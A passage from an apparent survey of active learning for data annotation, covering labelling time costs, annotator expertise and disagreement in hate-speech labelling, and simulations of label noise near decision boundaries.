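*Annotation Time Stamps*, by Tomanek and Hahn, gives a firmer estimate of how savings in tokens differ from savings in time. They timed two linguistics students who marked people, organisations and places in 3,113 sentences of news reports about plane crashes. The sentences were shuffled, which also separates difficulty from fatigue. When Tomanek and Hahn simulated active learning on the corpus, uncertainty sampling needed 32,513 tokens to reach an F-score of 89, while random selection needed 60,015, a saving of 46%. Measured by one student's recorded times, the saving was 33% (8,728 seconds against about 13,000), so each selected token took roughly 24% longer to label, on average,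 than a randomly chosen one. The two students also tended to slow down on the same blocks of sentences, and their labels matched the reference less well there.

Other studies found anything from a large saving in time to none. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, estimated a 77% reduction in hours for tagging English words by part of speech. Settles, Craven and Friedland reported in the same year that labelling time varies between examples and between annotators. According to Baldridge and Palmer, they also found that taking this time into account could make active learning more effective, but that how to predict the time an example would take remained poorly understood. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, two nurses labelled medical text. A new selection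 method had done better than random sampling in simulation, but with the nurses active learning did not always do better, because the selected sentences took much longer to label.

### An expert and a non-expert in Uspanteko

The astronomy students had similar training. In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) deliberately chose two annotators who differed in their knowledge of Uspanteko, the Mayan language whose morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) they labelled. Both were linguists with long field experience, but the expert had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a related language, while the non-expert had never worked on it and relied on a dictionary.

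Each annotator completed 56 rounds of 60 clauses. In each round, 20 clauses were selected in textual order, 20 at random and 20 by highest average entropy, and the model's suggested labels were shown for half of each group. Because the random and high-entropy clauses came in the same sessions, practice or tiredness should have affected both about equally.

The last column of the table compares the models' average error over the first 12,500 seconds of labelling, about three and a half hours.

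| Annotator | Suggestions shown | Label accuracy, random clauses | Label accuracy, uncertain clauses | Model error with uncertain clauses, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | no | 69.9% | 61.2% | 5.8% lower |
| Expert | yes | 68.3% | 59.8% | 4.5% lower |
| Non-expert | no | 74.4% | 60.0% | 6.6% lower |
| Non-expert | yes | 73.0% | 60.3% | 9.1% higher |

On uncertain clauses, accuracy fell by about nine points for the expert and 13 or 14 for the non-expert. The two annotators agreed on 74% to 84% of morphemes in clauses that both received through random selection, depending on who saw suggestions, but on 60% to 62% in clauses that both received through uncertainty sampling. This gap is larger than the one in the astronomy abstracts. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the selection rule may be part of the reason, since selecting by entropy does not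 exclude ambiguous examples the way selecting by divergence does.

Yet in three of the four rows, the less accurate labels produced the better model for the same labelling time. The exception is the non-expert who saw suggestions. Baldridge and Palmer suspect that an annotator who trusts the classifier is most easily misled where the classifier is unsure. They conclude that random selection with suggestions suited the non-expert best, but in their figures it nearly ties with uncertainty sampling without suggestions. The two approaches cut the model's error by 18.6% and 19.2% compared with labelling in textual order without suggestions.

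Surprisingly, the non-expert's labels were usually more accurate than the expert's. One reason is that the non-expert worked more carefully, taking 8.0 seconds per morpheme compared with the expert's 4.1. Another is that accuracy was measured against an older set of annotations with which the expert had come to disagree. For example, the expert gave 8.65% of tokens a new label for Spanish loans, and all of these counted as errors. Each annotator labelled some clauses twice, so their consistency can be checked. The expert repeated 87.8% of labels on uncertain clauses and 90.9% on random ones, while the non-expert repeated 77.7% and 86.6%. The random figures come from only about 50 clauses each, but the comparison suggests that the expert was applying a settled analysis to the hard clauses while the non-expert was more often guessing.

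Whether errors are consistent or random may matter more than how many there are. In *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning*, Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2011) introduced simulated errors into correct labels for the senses of a German verb. Active learning still beat random selection with 30% random errors, but it fell behind at around 20% when the errors consistently favoured the most common sense. The concern about errors came partly from an earlier experiment with real annotators. In *Bringing Active Learning to Life*, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Palmer could not reproduce, for fine-grained word senses, the gains that others had reported from simulations.

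### Measurements since 2023

Direct measurements are still scarce. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) states that examples hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, and cites two papers in support, the astronomy study and one from 2004.

*Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023) reports a newer result, on finding statements that express conflicting beliefs. Selecting the examples most likely to belong to this rare class produced the hardest batches, whose examples took almost a second longer to label than the average of 12.6 seconds. Entropy sampling and a rule that favours varied examples produced the next hardest. Kappa for the whole exercise was only 0.37, so the task was hard even without this selection.

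In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), people labelled successive rounds of selected emails. Their confidence in their labels kept falling, and one of the two groups labelled fewer than 50% of the emails correctly in most rounds. The paper suggests that confidence may have fallen because the selection gave increasing weight to model uncertainty. But everyone labelled the later rounds after the earlier ones, so fatigue could also have contributed. Ranking sentences after people have labelled them rules out that explanation.

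A larger version of the 2005 analysis is now possible. In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) released about 10,500 photographs of easily confused animals, each with a verified species, around five independent labels and the time each label took. Individual labels were right 67% of the time, and majority votes 81%. Most datasets lack repeated labels on the items where this analysis would need them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of German TikTok comments, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had several people label each comment in the test set but only one person label each comment in the pool, so agreement on the comments that active learning selected is unknown.

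## Toxic and hateful comments: active learning where people disagree

The astronomy students mostly disagreed about where a phrase ended, and a written rule could have settled many of those cases. People who label hateful comments also disagree about how much hostility is too much, which is harder to settle with a rule. Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (*Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, 2023) tested how active learning performs under this kind of disagreement and proposed a method for selecting examples that takes it into account.

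### Comparing the model's uncertainty with people's

They compare how unsure the model is about a comment with how much annotators disagree about it. The table shows the four combinations for a yes-or-no label, with entropy in bits.

| Model's prediction | Annotators | Model entropy | Annotator entropy | Difference | Labels worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | split evenly | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
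| 50/50 | unanimous | 1 | 0 | 1 | one |
| certain | split evenly | 0 | 1 | 1 | several |
| certain | unanimous | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Uncertainty sampling treats the first two rows alike, although a label would help only in the second. One label is enough there, because a second annotator would give the same one. In the third row, people disagree about the comment but the model is confident. Uncertainty sampling therefore skips the comment, though several labels would reveal the disagreement.

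This reasoning assumes that the model should predict how annotators' labels are distributed, not just the most common label. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 95% when 60% of annotators would choose it predicts the majority label correctly but overstates how much annotators agree. Baumler and colleagues therefore score models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. If $p$ is the annotators' distribution, $q$ is the model's and $m$ is the average of the two, the score is $\frac{1}{2}D(p\|m) + \frac{1}{2}D(q\|m)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the astronomy study.

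The annotators' entropy is unknown before anyone has labelled a comment, so their method, Disagreement Aware Active Learning (DAAL), has to predict it:

1. Several annotators label a small random set of comments, and the entropy of each comment's labels is calculated from their answers.
2. A second model learns to predict that entropy from the text.
3. In each round, DAAL selects the comments with the largest absolute difference between the classifier's entropy and the predicted annotator entropy, and buys one label for each. It may select a comment that already has labels.
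4. The classifier retrains after every ten labels.

The second model learns from rough data. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, three annotators will still all agree 37% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero. Even so, a starting set of about 100 comments with three labels each was close to the best for one of the tasks.

DAAL can also miss the model's confident errors, because different distributions can have the same entropy. If the model is certain that a comment is harmless and every annotator would call it abusive, both entropies are zero, so DAAL doesn't prioritize the comment. Uncertainty sampling has the same problem.

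Model uncertainty seems to overlap only partly with disagreement among annotators. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compared the two on 1,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, a collection that Baumler and colleagues also used. Four common measures of a language model's uncertainty, such as its stated confidence, had correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 with annotator disagreement, though the small number of labels per comment probably lowered these figures. For images, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55. Uncertainty sampling should therefore select more contested comments than random sampling would, but still miss many of them.

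### Where uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice

Baumler and colleagues ran simulations on two collections of comments that already had several labels each. The first was 17,282 YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments from Measuring Hate Speech, with an average of 3.35 labels per comment. They used three of its questions: whether a comment is disrespectful, whether it dehumanises people and whether it calls for genocide. The second was 20,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, rated for toxicity, with ten labels each. They repeated the test on this collection with five labels per comment. All the ratings use five-point scales, so some of the disagreement is only between neighbouring points.

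The table shows how many times more labels each alternative needed to match DAAL. "Over" means the alternative never matched DAAL with the labels it had. Labels came either one at a time or as a full set, meaning every available label for a selected comment.

| Question | Chance that two annotators disagree | Random, one at a time | Random, full set | Entropy, one at a time | Entropy, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
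| Dehumanising | 69% | 1.80 | 2.05 | over 2.32 | over 7.60 |
| Toxicity, ten labels | 52% | over 1.20 | 1.46 | over 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, five labels | 52% | over 1.25 | over 4.18 | over 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Disrespect | 52% | 1.25 | 1.44 | over 1.47 | 3.52 |
| Genocide | 37% | over 1.25 | over 4.20 | over 1.28 | over 2.80 |

On the dehumanising question, where people disagreed most, entropy sampling did clearly worse than random choice. The gap was smaller when Baumler and colleagues scored the models by accuracy. The result for the genocide question is less clear. They report in the main text that entropy sampling did better, but in the appendix that random choice reached the same divergence with fewer labels.

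For a more direct test, Baumler and colleagues reran both methods on the disrespect question, using only comments on which all annotators agreed. With full sets of labels, random choice had won on the complete pool, but entropy sampling won on the unanimous comments. With one label at a time, entropy sampling was ahead early on, but the final scores did not differ significantly. Because the question and the selection rule stayed the same, this is good evidence that contested comments had held entropy sampling back.

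The rate of disagreement doesn't fully explain the results, though. It is almost identical for toxicity and disrespect, yet entropy sampling with full sets of labels slightly beat DAAL on toxicity but needed 3.52 times as many labels as DAAL on disrespect. The toxicity annotators mostly used two of the five ratings, and each selected comment came with five or ten labels instead of about three. A full set of ten comes close to measuring the split directly, so DAAL's prediction can add less.

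On average, the best alternative for each question needed at least 1.23 times as many labels as DAAL. The difference was largest on the dehumanising question, where DAAL needed about 566 labels to reach a given score and the best alternative needed 1,022. But 300 of those 566 labels were for random comments used to train the entropy predictor, so the selection rule chose fewer than half of the 566.

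On the disrespect question, training on majority votes instead of individual labels lowered the macro F1 score (the F-score averaged over the possible ratings) by 7% with random selection and 11% with entropy sampling. By the end of training, the choice between majority votes and individual labels made more difference than the selection rule.

DAAL learns only the disagreements among the people who labelled its data. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, 67.9% of the annotators were white, straight and cisgender, while 0.4% of the comments targeted people who were all three. The predicted entropy for a comment may be low just because few annotators belonged to the group it attacks.

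### Choosing the annotator as well as the comment

When the label depends on the annotator, a selection rule can choose the annotator as well as the comment. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a network with a shared text encoder and a separate output layer (head) for each annotator. They compared five ways to choose the next label: at random, by the entropy of one annotator's head, by the entropy of all the heads combined, by the variance of the heads' predictions, and by the sum of the individual and combined entropies.

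They simulated this on 1,120 tweets about Brexit, each labelled by the same six people, and on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 people. Combined entropy worked fairly well on both datasets, while individual entropy worked well only on Gab. Scores levelled off after about 30% of the labels. By then the vote-variance rule, for example, had reached an F1 of 52.3, compared with 55.8 for training on all the labels.

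It isn't clear how much of that saving comes from active selection. On the Gab posts, all five methods, including random choice, predicted the majority label about equally well. The separate heads had their clearest advantage in predicting which comments people would disagree about. Wang and Plank showed this with randomly chosen labels, so the gain came from modelling annotators individually rather than from active selection. The method also requires identifiable annotators who stay long enough for the model to learn their habits.

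van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, split the choice into two steps. One rule picks the example, at random or by entropy, and another picks the person. The person can be random, or the annotator who has most often used the label that is rarest so far, or the one whose earlier examples are least like this one, or the one whose labelling history differs most from that of the others available.

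Their largest reduction in labels over ordinary active learning came on a set of 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 safety judgements each. Ordinary active learning, which collected every judgement for each selected conversation, used 0.1% fewer labels than training on the whole set. Collecting one judgement at a time from a random annotator used 37% fewer, and the best rule for choosing the annotator used 38% fewer. Nearly all the reduction therefore came from not collecting every judgement for each selected conversation.

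Choosing the annotator did change whose views the model learned. With the rule that favours annotators with unusual labelling histories, the model's divergence from the 10% of annotators it matched worst fell from 0.453 to 0.370, but its divergence from the overall distribution rose from 0.100 to 0.142.

The Measuring Hate Speech dataset has about three labels per comment, so there were few annotators to choose between, and the choice made little difference. These runs still support what Baumler and colleagues found on the dehumanising question. With random sampling, van der Meer and colleagues' models reached their best validation score using at least 50% fewer labels than the full set, compared with 3% to 24% fewer with entropy sampling. The final divergence was about the same for both methods.

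Models of individual annotators are meant to preserve dissenters' views. However, in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found across a large collection of datasets that these models are generally worse at predicting people who tend to disagree with others.

### Mistakes and differences in judgement

DAAL and the annotator-choosing methods treat disagreement as worth learning. Gruber and colleagues object that active learning research has tended to treat either all differences between labels as noise or all of them as human label variation. Real data contain both, so additional labels should be used to outvote mistakes but to measure how annotators split on contested comments.

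Gruber and colleagues argue that if some of the variation is legitimate, most of the active learning loop has to change. Training and evaluation need measures that compare distributions. The selection rule has to allow several labels for one example, which is also an argument against rules that only seek a representative sample. It also matters who supplies each label. They propose no algorithm and ran no experiments.

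They also point out that people often argue in a circle, concluding that a task is subjective because annotators disagree, then citing its subjectivity as the reason not to count the disagreement as error. Avoiding this requires other evidence, such as annotators' reasons for their labels. They cite work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues in which annotators explained their labels and then judged in a second round whether the explanations were valid.

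*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led them to their answer. Of the 950 test posts without a unanimous label, 42.6% were split only between hateful and offensive.

On those posts, pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap (the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted) was 0.586, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these disagreements. Some could still come from misunderstanding, since two people can highlight the same insult while only one notices that the writer was quoting it.

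Muhumuza and colleagues' classifiers matched the majority label on about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of the others. Training on the full distribution of labels made no significant difference, and using separate heads for each annotator lowered agreement on the non-unanimous posts to 54.5%. These low scores are partly a result of using the majority label as the measure, although the researchers interpret them as a failure of all three methods. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three annotators split two to one on such posts, the majority label is "hateful" only 60% of the time, so even a model that predicted the true proportions exactly could match it on no more than 60% of them.

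### A moderation system still has to decide

One objection to keeping the disagreement is that a platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and a predicted split of 60 to 40 doesn't settle which. Muhumuza and colleagues make a version of this point about their own separate-heads model, which they call "not a deployed solution". The model was less confident when it was wrong, but it was also less accurate.

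Baumler and colleagues reply that a distribution helps with the decision because false alarms and missed abuse have different consequences. Suppose that wrongly removing a comment is three times as bad as wrongly leaving it up. If the platform treats the share of annotators who would call a comment abusive as the probability that it is abusive, it should remove the comment only when that share is above 75%. It would then leave up a comment at 60% and remove one at 95%. Both comments get the same majority label, "abusive", so training on majority labels does little to help a model distinguish them.

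This answers only part of the objection. The calculation counts every annotator's opinion equally, and a platform may have good reason not to, for instance if the people a comment attacks are a small minority of the annotators. Wawer and Chudziak argue that when moderators understand a comment in the same way but still reach different verdicts, a better model won't help, and somebody has to decide which values take priority. Sending the comment to a human reviewer doesn't avoid this, because without a rule to apply, the reviewer is one more annotator, and the outcome on an evenly split comment depends on who reviews it.

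Once a platform has such a rule and asks annotators to apply it, at least one of two annotators who disagree about a comment it covers is wrong. If they were giving their own opinions, both could be correct. The case for preserving human label variation is therefore strongest where the policy doesn't cover the comment or where the platform wants to know what its users think. Elsewhere, asking annotators a clearer question may help more than improving the method for selecting comments.

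### German TikTok comments in 2026

Hakimi and colleagues asked a clearer question. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties, and annotators had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. A language model first reduced 277,902 comments to 25,974 that mentioned immigration, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of those.

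In a pilot, ten other crowdworkers had answered a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.175. The researchers then asked annotators two questions instead, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes. Krippendorff's alpha for the resulting label was 0.49 on 200 comments labelled by all six people and 0.43 on 950 labelled by three.

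The new questions do not explain all of this improvement. The annotators were different people, and the researchers had dropped two of the eight they recruited, one for failing attention checks and the other for agreeing too little with the rest. Removing someone for disagreeing automatically raises agreement. The language model GPT-5.2 provides a cleaner comparison because it labelled the same 1,200 comments both ways. It matched the human majority on 77.3% of them with one question and 84.4% with two, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

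Annotators agreed less on whether a comment was hostile (alpha 0.43 to 0.49) than on whether it referred to immigration (alpha 0.57 to 0.59).

Agreement varied widely by topic. Two annotators gave the same label to 56% of comments about violent crime, 61% of those about border control, 65% of those about refugees and 69% of those about Islam. They agreed on 95% of comments cheering on the far-right party AfD. The contested topics had only 10 to 20 comments each, so their figures are rough. On 12 comments expressing general rejection, annotators agreed 92% of the time, but alpha was −0.03 because they rarely labelled any of them hostile.

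An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and matched the majority on 88.3%. The expert matched the majority on 96.3% of the 81 comments where the crowd had been unanimous, and on 71.8% of the other 39. Majority labels therefore look dependable where annotators agree, but less so where they don't.

Each comment available for active learning had a label from only one annotator. In the main round, the strictest annotator called 37% of comments hostile and the most lenient 16%. The gap was wider on some topics, such as welfare and economic competition, where the strictest annotator's rate was 65% and the others' ranged from 18% to 33%. Whether a comment on these topics entered the training data as hostile depended heavily on which annotator's batch it was in.

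In the simulated active learning runs, each classifier started with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds. With human labels, entropy sampling had a macro F1 score of 0.658, averaged over the rounds and four classifiers, compared with 0.647 for random choice. Entropy sampling was ahead on three of the classifiers and behind on the fourth. BALD, which is supposed to pass over ambiguous examples, averaged 0.644, so discounting ambiguity did not help here. Hakimi and colleagues suspect that the language model's filter had already picked out many of the useful comments, leaving little for any selection rule to add. Labels that varied with the annotator may also have played a part, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

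Their appendices give no agreement figures for the comments that active learning selected, but the same data include 1,200 other comments with three to six labels each. As a substitute, one could rank those comments by a classifier's entropy and compare agreement at the top and bottom of the ranking. This would repeat the astronomy analysis on a task where people disagree far more.

### Confident errors and the review queue

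Hakimi and colleagues also trained classifiers on labels from language models. Three of the four classifiers were more accurate when trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool, which cost $28, than on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. But the classifiers' errors differed, depending on the labels, in one way that matters for moderation. The ranges in the table cover the four classifiers.

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Average confidence when wrong | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
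|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | 0.63–0.70 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 25,000 | 0.69–0.75 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | about 25,000 | 0.72–0.80 | 21–39% |

Some moderation systems send a comment to a human reviewer when the classifier's confidence is low. If the cut-off is 90%, reviewers would never see 2 to 14 of every 100 errors made by a classifier trained on human labels, compared with 11 to 30 for one trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39 for one trained on Qwen3.5's.

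The researchers attribute the higher confidence to the language models' labels. The labels could have this effect because a language model applies a single consistent standard, so the classifier never learns that people differ. But the classifiers trained on machine labels also had more than six times as much training data, which could raise confidence by itself. The published comparison doesn't include confidence figures for equal numbers of labels.

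A classifier trained on human labels can also be too confident about an ambiguous comment. One comment read, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an emoji suggesting sarcasm and the word *Leitkultur*, a loaded term for the idea that immigrants should adopt the dominant culture. The writer could be mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate. Three classifiers, trained on labels from people, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 respectively, all gave the same wrong answer, with confidence of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.92. If comments with confidence below 0.90 went to a reviewer, only the classifier trained on human labels would have sent this one, by a margin of 0.02.

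## Simulated labelling errors: whether mistakes near the boundary do more harm

When people label selected examples, nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong, so the damage from errors is hard to measure. Researchers can instead simulate errors by taking labels they treat as correct and changing some of them on purpose. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer did this for word senses and found that consistent errors did more damage than random ones. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) used the same approach to test whether it matters where the errors fall.

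Uy distinguishes two ways in which borderline examples could harm a model. The first is exposure, meaning that uncertainty sampling may collect more wrong labels because it selects examples that people often get wrong. The second is location, meaning that each wrong label may do more damage near the boundary than elsewhere. Better labels for the selected examples should solve an exposure problem, but if the cause is location, the selection rule itself is the problem, because even a few errors near the boundary would do serious harm.

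### Generating errors near a boundary

Uy used three public datasets with two classes each: 569 breast tumours (malignant or benign), 1,372 banknotes (genuine or forged) and 19,020 events from MAGIC, a gamma-ray telescope (gamma rays or background).

To decide which examples were difficult, Uy trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. It gave each example $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to the positive class, using only trees that had not trained on that example. The difficulty score is $d_i = 1 - |2p_i - 1|$, which is 1 when the forest is undecided and 0 when it is certain. For an average error rate $\rho$ and an average difficulty $\bar{d}$, the probability that example $i$ gets a wrong label is

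$$q_i = \rho + \gamma\,(d_i - \bar{d}), \qquad \gamma = 0.9 \min\left\{\frac{\rho}{\bar{d}},\ \frac{0.45 - \rho}{1 - \bar{d}}\right\}$$

The formula keeps the average error probability at $\rho$ and makes errors more likely as difficulty rises. It also keeps every error probability below 45%, so even the hardest example is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. The table gives an example with an average difficulty of 0.2.

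| Average error rate | Error rate on the easiest examples | Error rate on the hardest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 41.5% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 26.6% | 43.5% |

Because of the 45% limit, errors spread out more evenly as the average error rate rises, so the simulation tests strongly concentrated errors only at the lower rates.

Uy compared this difficulty-dependent noise with random noise, which gives every label the same chance of being wrong. Each run started with 20 correct labels and added five at a time until there were 120. The model was logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary between the classes. Uy repeated the experiment at nine error rates from 0 to 30%, using 100 random seeds that each split the data differently. Uncertainty sampling and random selection drew from the same pool with the same wrong labels, so one could collect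 more errors than the other only by choosing different examples.

### Uncertainty sampling kept its lead

The main measure was balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy on each of the two classes), averaged over the run from 20 to 120 labels. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.77 percentage points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC. In a longer run on the tumours, the lead peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 points by 400 labels.

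On the tumour data, difficulty-dependent noise reduced this lead by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random noise did at every rate from 2.5% to 20%. That difference is large compared with a lead of 1.77 points. At 25% and 30% the effect was less clear, perhaps because the errors were no longer very concentrated. On the banknote and MAGIC data, Uy found no significant difference between the two kinds of noise at any rate.

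Uncertainty sampling kept an average lead over random selection on all three datasets, with both kinds of noise, up to the highest rate of 30%. Its weakest result was on the tumours with 30% difficulty-dependent noise, where it finished 0.24 points behind random selection at 120 labels, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.33 points behind to 0.91 ahead.

### Matching the number of errors

To test whether it matters where errors fall, and not just how many there are, Uy ran uncertainty sampling again with random errors at the rate found among the selected examples. For example, annotators might mislabel 10% of the pool but 20% of the examples that uncertainty sampling selects. The control would then mislabel examples at random at a rate of 20%. The model would train on about as many wrong labels as before, but they would no longer fall mainly on difficult examples. If errors on difficult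 examples do more harm, the control should produce the better model.

None of the 24 comparisons (three datasets at eight error rates) showed significant extra harm from errors on difficult examples. In two comparisons on MAGIC, difficulty-dependent noise gave a significantly better model, by 1.38 points at an average error rate of 10% and 1.89 points at 15%.

Uy does not identify the cause, but it may be the way logistic regression learns. The penalty for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The penalty for a wrong label is 0.69 on a borderline example, where the model gives that label 50%, but 4.6 on an obvious example, where the model gives it 1%, and the error on the obvious example affects the boundary much more. Uncertainty sampling selects some obvious examples, especially early on, when the model's boundary is still in the wrong place.

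The control is approximate because it matches the average number of errors at 120 labels across the 100 seeds (to within one percentage point), but not the number in each run or when the errors occurred.

The simulation is also easier than real labelling in several ways. The first 20 labels are always correct, so with a 30% error rate, random selection ends with only about 25% wrong labels. Each error is independent, unlike the errors of annotators who misread a policy. The difficulty scores come from a random forest and may not match what people find hard. Logistic regression with a few features also has little capacity to memorise individual wrong labels, which a large neural network can do. The results are good evidence against a general rule that errors near the boundary do more harm, but they can't rule out that such errors do more harm in a particular task.

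### Better accuracy but worse detection

On MAGIC, even when every label was correct, uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection on a measure that balanced accuracy doesn't capture. Uy set each model's threshold to let through only a small share of background events, and uncertainty sampling detected fewer gamma rays at every threshold tested. But its balanced accuracy after 120 labels was 1.12 points higher than random selection's.

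| Background events let through | Change in gamma rays detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | −3.2 points |
| 2% | −5.2 points |
| 5% | −8.3 points |
| 10% | −9.2 points |

Balanced accuracy depends only on which side of one threshold each example falls. Detection at a low false-positive rate depends on how the model ranks the examples it scores highly. Uncertainty sampling mostly selects examples with predicted probabilities near 0.5, so the model may learn little about which of its high scores are wrong. Uy did not test this explanation.

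This matters for filters because harmless content usually far outnumbers harmful content. Suppose a service receives a million harmless messages and 1,000 harmful ones each day. A false-positive rate of 1% blocks 10,000 harmless messages, so the operator can't loosen the threshold much. At that setting, a drop of 3.2 points means 32 more harmful messages get through each day, even though balanced accuracy has risen. The MAGIC result is only one case, and its 1% figure is rough because each test set allowed at most 13 false positives. But it shows why a team should evaluate a selection rule at the threshold the filter will use.

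### A simulation in which random selection won

Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, reached a less favourable result for uncertainty sampling. They assumed that people make more mistakes where the model is unsure. They credited this idea to Du and Ling's *Active Learning with Human-Like Noisy Oracle* (2010) but quoted no measurements from it.

In their simplest simulation, an annotator with accuracy $a$ mislabels an example whenever $e(1-a)$ is at least 0.2, where $e$ is the entropy of the model's prediction. With two classes, an annotator with 60% accuracy is therefore wrong whenever the model is less than about 80% confident, and right otherwise. When annotators received examples at random, entropy sampling scored below random selection on four of five datasets. On a set of spam emails, for example, its F1 score was 0.879, compared with 0.904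 for random selection.

These errors are much more severe than Uy's. No label in Uy's simulation has more than a 45% chance of being wrong, so correct labels should still outnumber errors, even near the boundary. In the simulation by Ahadi and colleagues, a weak annotator mislabels every case near the boundary, where entropy sampling concentrates its selections, so the model learns the opposite of the truth there.

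Ahadi and colleagues also used real labels, from 44 crowdworkers who had sorted 700 music clips by genre. A noise model fitted to 589 of these labels showed more errors on clips where the classifier was less certain. This directly supports the assumption, though the evidence comes from one task.

They then compared two ways of handling the uncertain clips. Entropy sampling that sent the most uncertain clips to the most accurate workers reached an F1 score of 0.690. Their method, which also skipped clips whose labels were too likely to be wrong, reached 0.682. In the harsher simulation, adding the same skipping rule raised F1 from 0.358 to 0.778 on a heart-disease dataset. So skipping helped when labels on borderline examples were almost certain to be wrong, but not when errors followed a pattern fitted to real workers. The music test was also partly simulated, because the workers had labelled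 fewer than 10% of the possible worker–clip pairs and the noise model filled in missing labels.

### When classes overlap

Uncertainty sampling can settle on the wrong boundary even if annotators never make a mistake. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues proved this in *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (2021) for a simple classifier of points on a line. The classifier averages the positions of the examples in each class and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. Uncertainty sampling then requests a label for a point exactly on that boundary.

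Suppose two overlapping classes have their true boundary at 0, and a learner starts with one example from each, at −0.6 and 1.4. It first queries the midpoint, 0.4. Most examples there belong to the right-hand class, but this one belongs to the left. The left average moves to −0.1, and the next query is at 0.65. If that example also belongs to the left-hand class, the left average moves to 0.15. Both averages are now to the right of 0. Every later query falls between them and moves one towards the other, so the learner's boundary can never get back to 0.

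In 1,000 simulated runs for each setting, the chance that the true boundary could still be reached kept falling as labels accumulated, and it was lower when the classes overlapped more. In a separate comparison, uncertainty sampling beat random selection when the classes did not overlap, but when they did, it was slightly better for the first few labels and then worse. Drawing examples from a pool of 25,000 gave nearly the same results as generating them.

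Annotator error would have the same effect as overlap, since both produce mixed labels around the boundary. But the problem depends heavily on the classifier. Penzel and colleagues describe their classifier as closely related to logistic regression, yet it goes wrong because it averages the positions of examples that the selection rule has crowded together. Logistic regression estimates how the probability of each label changes with position, and choosing examples by position doesn't bias that estimate if the model has the right form. This may partly explain why Uy saw no such failure.

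### Questions a model cannot learn

Models stay uncertain about some examples because they lack an ability they need. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods, including BALD, on models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, the methods failed to outperform random selection.

They traced this to groups of questions that the methods tended to select but the models could not learn. Some questions required reading text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol means. Others were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?", which can have several correct answers. As they removed these questions from the pool, active learning became more efficient.

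Only the vague questions are hard for annotators. Annotators can easily read a word on a car, but a model that cannot read text learns little from the correct answer. Better labelling would not have helped, because the experiments used the datasets' existing answers.

Karamcheti and colleagues identified these questions by tracking the model's confidence in the right answer to each one during training. If that confidence stays low and hardly changes, the question is probably too hard for the model to learn. The check requires the right answer, so it can't screen unlabelled examples directly, but it can show which types of question are not worth buying more labels for. Those types would need to be reassessed whenever the model changes, since a newer model may be able to read text in images.

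Active learning can lose to random selection for reasons other than unlearnable examples. In a synthetic test by Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt, where some clusters had random labels, least-confidence sampling averaged 26.7% accuracy on the task with two features, while random selection averaged 38.6%, even though least-confidence sampling had selected fewer of the randomly labelled points. A rule that used the true labels to avoid most of the noisy points did even worse, at 24.5%. The researchers attribute the poor results to a lack of variety in the selected points. On the task with 40 features, least-confidence sampling did better than random selection, averaging 58.0% against 50.7%.

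### The arithmetic of relabelling

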